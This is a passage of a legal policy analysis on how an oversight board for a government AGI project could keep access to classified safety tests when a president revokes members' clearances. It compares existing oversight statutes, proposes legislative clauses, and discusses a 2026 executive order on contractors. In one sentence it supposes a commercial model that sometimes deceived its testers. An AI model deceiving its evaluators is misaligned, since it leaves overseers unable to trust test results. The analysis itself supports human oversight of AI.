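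In The Steady State's *Judicial Constraint of President's Security Clearance Authority Affirmed*, J. William Leonard, who directed ISOO under President George W. Bush, cites the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for new limits on presidents. He also points to a 1992 law on records of President Kennedy's assassination. That law created a review board to rule on agencies' requests to postpone disclosure, though the president made the final decision on executive branch records. Nominees to the board had to qualify for security clearances before a Senate committee considered their nominations. The same rule could ensure that no member of an AGI board took office and then waited a year for a first clearance.

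The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has a statutory right to obtain "all relevant records" from any executive agency, including classified ones "consistent with applicable law". If the board thinks someone has unreasonably refused a request, it reports this to the agency head, who "shall ensure" that it gets what it needs. Since 2015, however, the law has not entitled the board to information about covert actions.

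Its clearance clause is much weaker. Agencies must help members and staff get clearances quickly, but only "to the extent possible under existing procedures and requirements". Those procedures come largely from Order 12968, so an agency that turned down a member under the order could say that it had complied with the statute. The clause does not require a special report to Congress after a denial or let the member sue. If Congress copied it into an AGI board's law, the computer scientist would be guaranteed little more than prompt processing of a clearance application.

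The law is worded more strongly for inspectors general. The Inspector General Act gives them "timely access to all records" of their agency that relate to their work. Congress strengthened this in 2016, after the Office of Legal Counsel had read other laws as limiting what the Justice Department's inspector general could see. They now have this access "notwithstanding any other provision of law" unless a statute expressly names the inspector general and limits that access.

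The same act makes an exception for some of the most secret work. When an inquiry needs information on subjects such as intelligence matters or sensitive operational plans, the Pentagon's inspector general comes under the "authority, direction, and control" of the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary may stop the inquiry if necessary to preserve national security interests. The inspector general then has 30 days to notify committees of Congress, and the Secretary has another 30 to give them reasons. The CIA's director has a similar power but must send reasons within seven days. The act provides no appeal to a court. If the Pentagon rules applied to a board reviewing an AGI project there, and officials blocked a safety review as a training run began, Congress might not learn why until two months into the run.

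A different law, 50 U.S.C. 3341(j), bars officials from retaliating against an employee for certain lawful disclosures and complaints by acting against the employee's "security clearance or access determination". The words "access determination" could extend this protection beyond formal revocations. The agency decides the complaint first, and the employee can then seek review by a panel of inspectors general. The agency wins if it shows that it would have acted the same way anyway, and reviewers must give its view of the security threat "utmost deference". The law gives employees no right to sue over the merits of a clearance decision.

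It would also probably miss the most obvious case, in which the computer scientist loses her clearance because she voted against a training run, since a vote isn't a disclosure of wrongdoing. She might be covered if she lost it after reporting a crime at the project to an inspector general. To protect her in both cases, Congress would have to add votes, questions and dissents to the list.

The last model is the surveillance court's panel of outside advisers. The court must designate at least five people who can argue points that the government might leave out. It chooses them, but they must be "determined to be eligible for access to classified information", and the executive makes that determination. An adviser may see classified material only "to the extent consistent with the national security". This rule gives a rejected adviser no remedy, but the court can appoint someone else from the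 panel. The court also has some leverage, because the government needs its approval for many wiretaps and a judge who cannot get a proper answer can refuse it.

None of these laws gives an overseer an absolute right to see secrets. To guarantee access for the AGI oversight board, Congress would have to write a new law, which it could do in several ways. Suppose again that four of the seven members oppose the training run, a majority of votes cast decides, and the president plans to exclude two opponents and win 3–2.

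### Access by virtue of office

The most direct clause would give each member access to the project's information by virtue of office, as members of Congress and judges have. To satisfy *Lee*, it should state expressly that no member can be refused on the basis of clearance, need-to-know or special access program rules. It should also cover the board's engineers, because the president could otherwise exclude the people who check the tests for the members.

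On paper, this clause defeats the plan. Revoking a clearance would not affect the right to vote, so the run would fail 4–3. In practice, a project manager could still withhold the password to the test results, and the two opponents would have to vote without seeing them.

This version of the clause creates a high security risk. If one of the seven members began passing model weights to a foreign government, officials could not lawfully cut off her access until somebody removed her from office. This version is also the most vulnerable to constitutional challenge, because it lets the president make no judgment about a member.

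Congress could reduce both problems by requiring a full background investigation before confirmation and allowing an emergency suspension afterwards. The suspension might last 14 days and require the president's personal signature. That would bring the clause closer to H.R. 3829, but it would again let a president suspend two opponents the day before a vote, win approval 3–2, and restore them a week later. The law would therefore need to postpone any vote scheduled during a suspension.

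### Reasons, review and deadlines

A duty to send Congress written reasons would be much easier to defend. The Justice Department accepted such a duty in 1998, and in its 2011 opinion it accepted a notice requirement that covered revocations. The clause should apply to every refusal of information, including a decision not to read a member into a new program, because a rule limited to revocations would not have helped Jay Bybee. The computer scientist should also receive the reasons.

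With this clause alone, the run would still pass 3–2, but the clause might discourage a president who had no defensible reason. The security risk is fairly low, though a detailed explanation could expose an informant or warn a member that she is under investigation. A classified annex for a few committee leaders would limit the first risk, and the law could limit the second by delaying the member's copy of the explanation while investigators worked.

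Independent review could change the result even if it reversed only one of the president's two exclusions. If a reviewer restored one of the excluded opponents before the vote, the count would be 3–3 and the run would lack approval.

The choice of reviewer matters because the president can dismiss inspectors general, so a panel of them might hesitate to overrule him. Judges are better protected from pressure, but the government would argue that they have no standards for predicting whom to trust. Congress could ask them to decide an easier question, such as whether officials would have excluded the member if she had voted the other way. Courts decide similar questions in ordinary retaliation cases. Woodward and Kambli argue that when a decision is unreviewable, the procedure used to reach it is unreviewable too, and they rely partly on two Medicare cases. But Congress had barred review in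 both cases, so they would give little support for refusing review under a statute that expressly allowed it.

The security risk comes from the standard of proof. Suppose officials think there is a one-in-three chance that a member is working for a foreign service. The usual rules would let them revoke her clearance on far less doubt than that. A reviewer who asked whether she was more likely than not a spy would restore it. Asking only whether officials retaliated against her avoids some of this danger, because officials with real evidence could show that they would have revoked her clearance however she had voted.

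Deadlines would stop officials from keeping a member out through delay. Mark Zaid waited nine months for his injunction. If the board votes every three months, an excluded member could miss about three votes in that time. A law could give the agency 30 days to finish an inquiry and the reviewer another 14 to rule. The law must also specify what happens when someone misses a deadline, or officials could ignore it. If the member's access returned automatically, the president would gain nothing from delay. Congress should apply the same default to renewals, so that a clearance could not lapse in the fifth year of a seven-year term because nobody had finished the paperwork.

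However, some investigations take longer than 30 days for good reasons, especially when the evidence is abroad. Officials might also deny access on weak evidence just to avoid automatic restoration at the deadline. They should be able to ask the reviewer for more time.

### Replacement members

Congress could instead require that any excluded member be replaced, so that every seat is held by someone with access. But a carelessly drafted clause that let the president choose the replacements would help him more than having no clause. On a seven-member board opposed to him 4–3, excluding two opponents would let him win 3–2, and replacing them with supporters would widen the margin to 5–2.

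The law could avoid this by having the Senate confirm an alternate along with each member. The alternate would take the seat automatically if the member lost access, so the president would have picked any replacement before he knew how the vote would go. He might still get his approval if he had chosen alternates for their loyalty, but he could not choose them to fit the dispute.

To be ready to vote, alternates would have to follow the project's secret work. That would raise the number of members and alternates with access from seven to fourteen, giving foreign intelligence services twice as many targets. Withholding secrets from alternates until they took over would be safer, but they would then have to learn a complicated program in days.

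### A halt while a member is shut out

The last clause would let the president exclude any member but forbid the project to start a new training run while any member lacked access. If he excluded two opponents to get a run approved, the run could not start, so he would do better to try to persuade them. The halt should also apply while a seat is vacant, because *Slaughter* probably lets him dismiss the members of a board with a veto. Otherwise he could fire the two opponents and get the same 3–2 approval.

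This clause may also have the strongest constitutional basis, because Congress would be setting the terms on which it funds a program, not telling the president whom to trust with secrets. Congress could write the halt as a ban on spending money for new runs. Officials who knowingly violate such a ban risk criminal penalties, so the project's managers would have a personal reason to obey. The president's lawyers would reply that Congress may not use its control of money to take over a power that belongs to the president.

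Of all these clauses, this one poses the greatest security risk. If a foreign service compromised one member, the government would have to choose between leaving a spy in place and stopping the country's most important AI project. A rival might be content with either. The Senate could also stall the project by refusing to fill a seat. Congress could let the halt end once an alternate took over or a reviewer upheld the exclusion, with an outer limit of perhaps 60 days. That limit would cap the damage a spy could do, but a determined president would then know how long he had to wait for the project to resume.

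## What could a shut-out board still learn and do?

Suppose Congress has enacted none of these guarantees, and the president has cut off all seven members of the AGI oversight board from the project's secrets. They can still study public records and talk to people who have access, including members of Congress, the project's engineers and the companies that build its models. They could learn a good deal this way, though anyone who handed them the secret files would probably be committing a crime.

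### Congress

Members of Congress don't need clearances, and the National Security Act requires the president to ensure that the House and Senate intelligence committees are "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities, including significant ones that have not yet begun. If the NSA ran the AGI project, the committees would have a strong claim to hear about a major training run in advance.

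The act lets the president tell far fewer members of Congress about covert actions, which are operations to influence events abroad while hiding the US government's role. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may notify only eight people: the top two members of each intelligence committee and the party leaders in both chambers. The president must explain why, and after 180 days must either inform the full committees or explain why notice should stay limited. Training a model is not a covert action, but using one to sabotage a rival's data centers might be.

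Presidents have kept other briefings this small. Senator Jay Rockefeller was one of the few legislators who knew about President Bush's surveillance program. In 2003 he wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not evaluate the program without consulting staff. A senator reviewing an AGI project's safety tests without staff would have the same difficulty.

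A Defense Department project would fall under 10 U.S.C. 119, which covers special access programs. The department must notify the defense committees, meaning the armed services committees and the members who handle defense spending, at least 30 days before starting such a program. It must also report on its programs every year. The Secretary of Defense can omit details that would harm national security, but must then give them to the chair and senior minority member of each committee. At least a few legislators should therefore find out if managers moved a training run into a new program, even if the board might never discover the move by itself. They would learn the program's purpose and cost, but not necessarily how the model had performed in a particular test.

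An AGI project in a civilian department might fall under neither law. The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons agency has similar reporting duties, but a project elsewhere in the department might not.

An intelligence committee that knew about the run could not simply brief the board. Its chamber's rules let it share secrets with other committees and members, but give it no general power to share them with outsiders. It can vote to publish information, and if the president objects within five days, the full chamber can decide. The House committee used this procedure in 2018 to release a Republican memo about FBI surveillance, but President Trump supported the release.

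A single legislator could act faster. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting. The Supreme Court held that the Constitution protected him from prosecution for reading the papers there, but not for arranging to have them published privately. A senator who read the safety tests aloud at a hearing probably couldn't be prosecuted for it, though the Senate could still punish her. She might not be protected if she secretly gave the same pages to the computer scientist.

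Legislators can also give a warning without revealing the secret. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden said publicly that Americans would be angry when they learned how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, two years before Edward Snowden's leaks showed what Wyden meant. A similar warning could convince the board not to approve a run, even if the senator could not say what was wrong with it.

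The committees may have trouble getting information themselves. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 midterm elections and will take control on January 3, 2027. Caputo (2026) reported in *White House requires signoff before staffers testify to Congress* that on November 16 the White House began requiring its approval before agency staff testify. Sheppard's *The Stiff Arm Is Out Already* (2026), a law firm's commentary, states that two White House offices must agree and predicts that oversight will slow to a "snail's pace". The White House budget office has long cleared officials' written testimony, but the new rule covers whether they may appear at all.

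Legislators also face personal pressure. White House Counsel Will Scharf warned Representative Robert Garcia, who is expected to chair the House oversight committee, that planned investigations might involve "blatant criminality". A US attorney in Texas then told Garcia and several senators to preserve their records. Vladeck (2026), in *264. Congressional Oversight Isn't a Crime*, calls the threats "as offensive as they are empty".

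Committees can issue subpoenas, but enforcing one against a reluctant administration takes time. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019, and he testified in June 2021, after a settlement. Refusing to fund the next training run would be quicker, though a president could veto the funding bill.

### Whistleblowers

An engineer who knew that managers had hidden a failed safety test could not lawfully email the results to the computer scientist. Under the Espionage Act, willfully giving national defense information to someone not entitled to receive it is a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. The act makes no exception for exposing wrongdoing. It also covers a recipient who willfully keeps the material or passes it on, so the computer scientist could face charges too. The Atomic Energy Act has separate penalties that apply if the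 information is Restricted Data.

The nondisclosure agreement that everyone signs to get access also limits what board members can say. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it to the agency for review. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his profits, although the government had not claimed in the case that the book contained secrets. Board members who lose their clearances remain bound by their agreements and cannot freely discuss what they read while cleared.

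If the project counts as an intelligence activity, the engineer can lawfully report an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. Urgent concerns include serious lawbreaking and false statements to Congress, but not differences of opinion about policy. A report that managers had deleted test results would probably qualify. If she reported only that the model was too dangerous to train, officials could call it a policy disagreement.

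The inspector general of the intelligence community has 14 days to decide whether a complaint appears credible, and the Director of National Intelligence then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, the engineer who filed it can go to the committees herself after giving notice and following security instructions.

In 2019 the director missed that deadline for the complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine because Justice Department lawyers had advised him that it was not an urgent concern. The committees received it about three weeks late, after a public fight. Congress changed the law in 2022 so that inspectors general decide which complaints qualify. But a president can still dismiss an inspector general, and the engineer cannot ask a court to review how officials handled her complaint.

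She would also need a lawyer, who could hear classified details only with a clearance and the government's permission. The president's control over access therefore extends to her legal advice, as Mark Zaid's case showed. The law against retaliatory revocations does not give her a right to a lawyer with a clearance.

Many of the project's engineers might work for private contractors. Two statutes protect such employees if they tell members of Congress about lawbreaking or a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" connected to a contract. Neither applies to intelligence agencies, according to National Law Review's *EO 14438 Raises Whistleblower Retaliation Risks for Federal Contractors*. An engineer on a Department of Energy contract could rely on them, but one doing the same work on an NSA contract would need other protections.

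All these channels lead to inspectors general or Congress. To let an engineer warn the AGI oversight board directly, lawmakers would have to name the board as a lawful recipient and ensure that someone there could read the warning.

### AI companies and the order of November 2026

A company can tell the board about its own commercial model as long as the information is not classified and no contract forbids it. If the company refuses, the board would need the power to compel it. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board cannot issue subpoenas itself, but it can ask the Attorney General to subpoena a private company. The Attorney General then has 30 days to do so or explain in writing why not. An AGI board with the same power would have to persuade the Attorney General, a presidential appointee, to issue the subpoena.

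Congress can subpoena companies directly, but the Trump administration has recently tried to control how federal contractors respond. On November 20, 2026, the president signed Executive Order 14438, which requires contractors to notify the White House and their contracting agency immediately of any "pending or future congressional request" about their communications or work with the executive branch. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026), a law firm's analysis that quotes much of the order, reports that contractors must also obey instructions to withhold communications that officials consider covered by executive privilege. Executive privilege is the president's limited right to keep some internal communications confidential. Agencies must consider canceling the contracts of companies that disobey and barring them from future work.

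The order also covers subcontractors and applies to tens of thousands of businesses in all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026). The order does not define "federal contractor". Mayer Brown warns that it could reach any company with a federal contract, even if Congress is asking about something unrelated to that contract. An AI lab that sold one product to one department might therefore have to notify the White House before answering a committee's questions about safety.

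The administration says it is protecting confidential information. According to a passage of the order quoted in FedScoop's *Government contractors must alert White House of congressional requests, order says*, agencies will be "chilled from sharing" sensitive communications with contractors who might give them to Congress. The White House also accused congressional leaders of "harassing private companies". The confidentiality argument has some merit, because a company could hand over privileged documents before the president had a chance to object. That would justify a short review period, but the order sets no deadline for the review.

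Democrats reject the order. Representative Jamie Raskin, who is expected to chair the House Judiciary Committee, called it "unprecedented and blatantly unlawful". On December 3 he and Senator Richard Blumenthal sent the president a letter asking him to rescind it and comparing its threats to those of a "mob-boss". The letter has little legal effect, according to an Associated Press story, *Democrats ask Trump to rescind executive order on federal contractors* (Newsday, 2026). Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the order was "clearly unconstitutional".

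Law firms have mostly told clients that the conflict is unresolved. The order does not displace Congress's power to issue subpoenas or punish contempt, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Places Federal Contractors Between Congress And The Executive Branch* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *New Executive Order* (2026) points out that the order also gives companies no express defense if Congress holds them in contempt. The Justice Department would decide whether to prosecute, and the current administration is unlikely to charge a company for following the administration's own instructions, according to Steptoe's *New Executive Order Puts Federal Contractors At The Center Of Congressional Oversight* (2026). So for the next two years, an AI company with large government contracts would probably face more risk from the White House than from a congressional committee.

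A court challenge could attack the order on several grounds. The president relied partly on a statute meant to make government purchasing efficient, and National Law Review's *A Highwire Act* reports that commentators expect disputes over whether that statute authorizes the order, over Congress's subpoena power, and over contractors' free speech. No lawsuit appears to have been reported by early December, and the IBTimes UK's *Trump Signed 'Blatantly Unlawful' Order to Shield Firms* found no court ruling as of November 25. The order took effect immediately, but Moore & Van Allen's *New Executive Order Requires Federal Contractors to Notify the White House* (2026) says it is "not self-executing", because agencies still have to impose the duties on contractors. The White House budget office must also issue guidance but has no deadline for doing so.

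The order covers requests from Congress, so it would not clearly apply to a board inside the executive branch. A board inside the legislative branch could be less sure that it was exempt. Arnold & Porter's lawyers have asked whether the order covers requests from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programs for Congress, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions*. A president could also issue a second order naming the board.

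Even where the order applies, it does not let officials withhold everything a company knows. A lab's tests of its own commercial model, run without government involvement, are not communications with the executive branch. The lab's emails with the project's managers about those tests do count as such communications, so officials might claim privilege over them. According to Mayer Brown, the Justice Department concluded in August 2026 that executive privilege can cover some communications with "private advisers". Commentators dispute that view, but it could help the White House keep a company executive from describing what he had told the president about a model's risks.

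### Public evidence

The board could learn something about the project from the size of its data center. A large training run needs a data center full of specialized chips, which may draw hundreds of megawatts. Utility filings, construction permits and satellite images of cooling equipment can show that a data center is being built and roughly how much power it will use. The board's engineers could then estimate the largest training run the site could support in a given number of months.

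The board cannot tell from such an estimate whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one for millions of users, and it learns little about how dangerous either model is. The government could also hide more of the evidence by building on a military base with its own generators or by spreading the work across several commercial sites.

The board would learn less from budgets, because the government publishes its total intelligence spending each year but classifies most of the details. A sudden increase in an agency's public computing budget might justify a question to Congress, but the project's managers could put the money in the classified budget instead.

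If the project had adapted a commercial model, published tests of that model could help the board. A board that knew the commercial version sometimes deceived its testers could ask whether the government's version did the same. CAISI became a less reliable source of such tests after it reportedly stopped issuing public reports. Companies and independent researchers still publish their own tests, but these do not cover changes the government made in secret.

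OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) proposes making the government's use of AI "traceable and legible to authorized oversight". The company has promised oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and credits for its products. It also plans to test tools that let reviewers examine the records behind a government decision made with AI, including what officials asked the system and which other tools it used.

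These tools could save a small board a lot of time, since it could never read every record of a system that makes thousands of decisions a day. But OpenAI would share the evidence and findings only with authorized government officials, so board members without access could not use them. The offer also covers how agencies use AI, but not whether they should train a more powerful model.

### Acting without the secrets

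A board with no access can still refuse to approve a run. If the law requires its approval, the members can say that they were not shown the safety tests and will not approve a run they cannot review. They do not have to prove that the model is dangerous. The board could adopt this policy before any dispute, which would make it harder for the government to call a later refusal arbitrary.

This policy works best against a president who has shut everyone out. If he has excluded only two opponents, the other three members could still approve the project 3–2 unless the statute lets the board require that every member see the tests. The policy would also fail under a law that treated silence as approval. The president could still order the project to go ahead without the board's approval, but the managers would then be breaking the law that requires it, and they might be held accountable under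 a later administration.

The members could also report publicly that the government had denied them access. Marshall Jarrett's 2006 letter to Congress did this without revealing anything about the surveillance program. If the AI program's existence was secret, a board would have to word its report carefully, because a sentence like "We could not review the March training run" might reveal that there was one. Members who had signed nondisclosure agreements might also have to submit a draft for review.

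It would be safer for the board to publish a routine report every three months on how many requests for information it had made, how many the project had refused, and how many board members had full access. If the number with full access fell from seven to four, Congress and the press would know to ask why, without learning anything about the model. Officials might still try to classify these figures, but they would have trouble explaining how the figures could damage national security, especially if the board had published them from its first day.

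A lawsuit in the board's own name would be harder. The Justice Department normally controls lawsuits by executive agencies, so Congress would have to let the board hire its own lawyers. The government would then argue that the president should settle a dispute between two parts of the executive branch. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in 1974, when a special prosecutor sought President Nixon's tapes, but it relied on a regulation that gave the prosecutor unusual independence. Since *Slaughter*, a board with a veto would have more trouble claiming that kind of independence.

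Putting the board in the legislative branch would avoid the argument about internal disputes, but the board would still have to show an injury that a court can remedy. In 2002 the head of the GAO sued Vice President Cheney for records of his energy task force. A statute expressly allowed such suits, yet a trial judge dismissed the case because the GAO had not suffered a sufficiently concrete injury, and the GAO did not appeal. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit held that a group of House members had a sufficient injury to sue for agency records they had requested under a statute. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision, but the members dropped their suit and the Court vacated the D.C. Circuit's ruling in 2023.

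If the board got past these obstacles, it would do better to ask the court to stop the run than to ask it to restore anyone's clearance. A judge could decide whether the law required the board's approval, and whether the board had given it, without deciding whether the computer scientist was trustworthy or reading any safety tests. The government could claim that even confirming the run's existence would reveal a secret, and ask the judge to dismiss the case. That claim would be harder to make if the project had already asked the board, in an unclassified letter, to approve the run.
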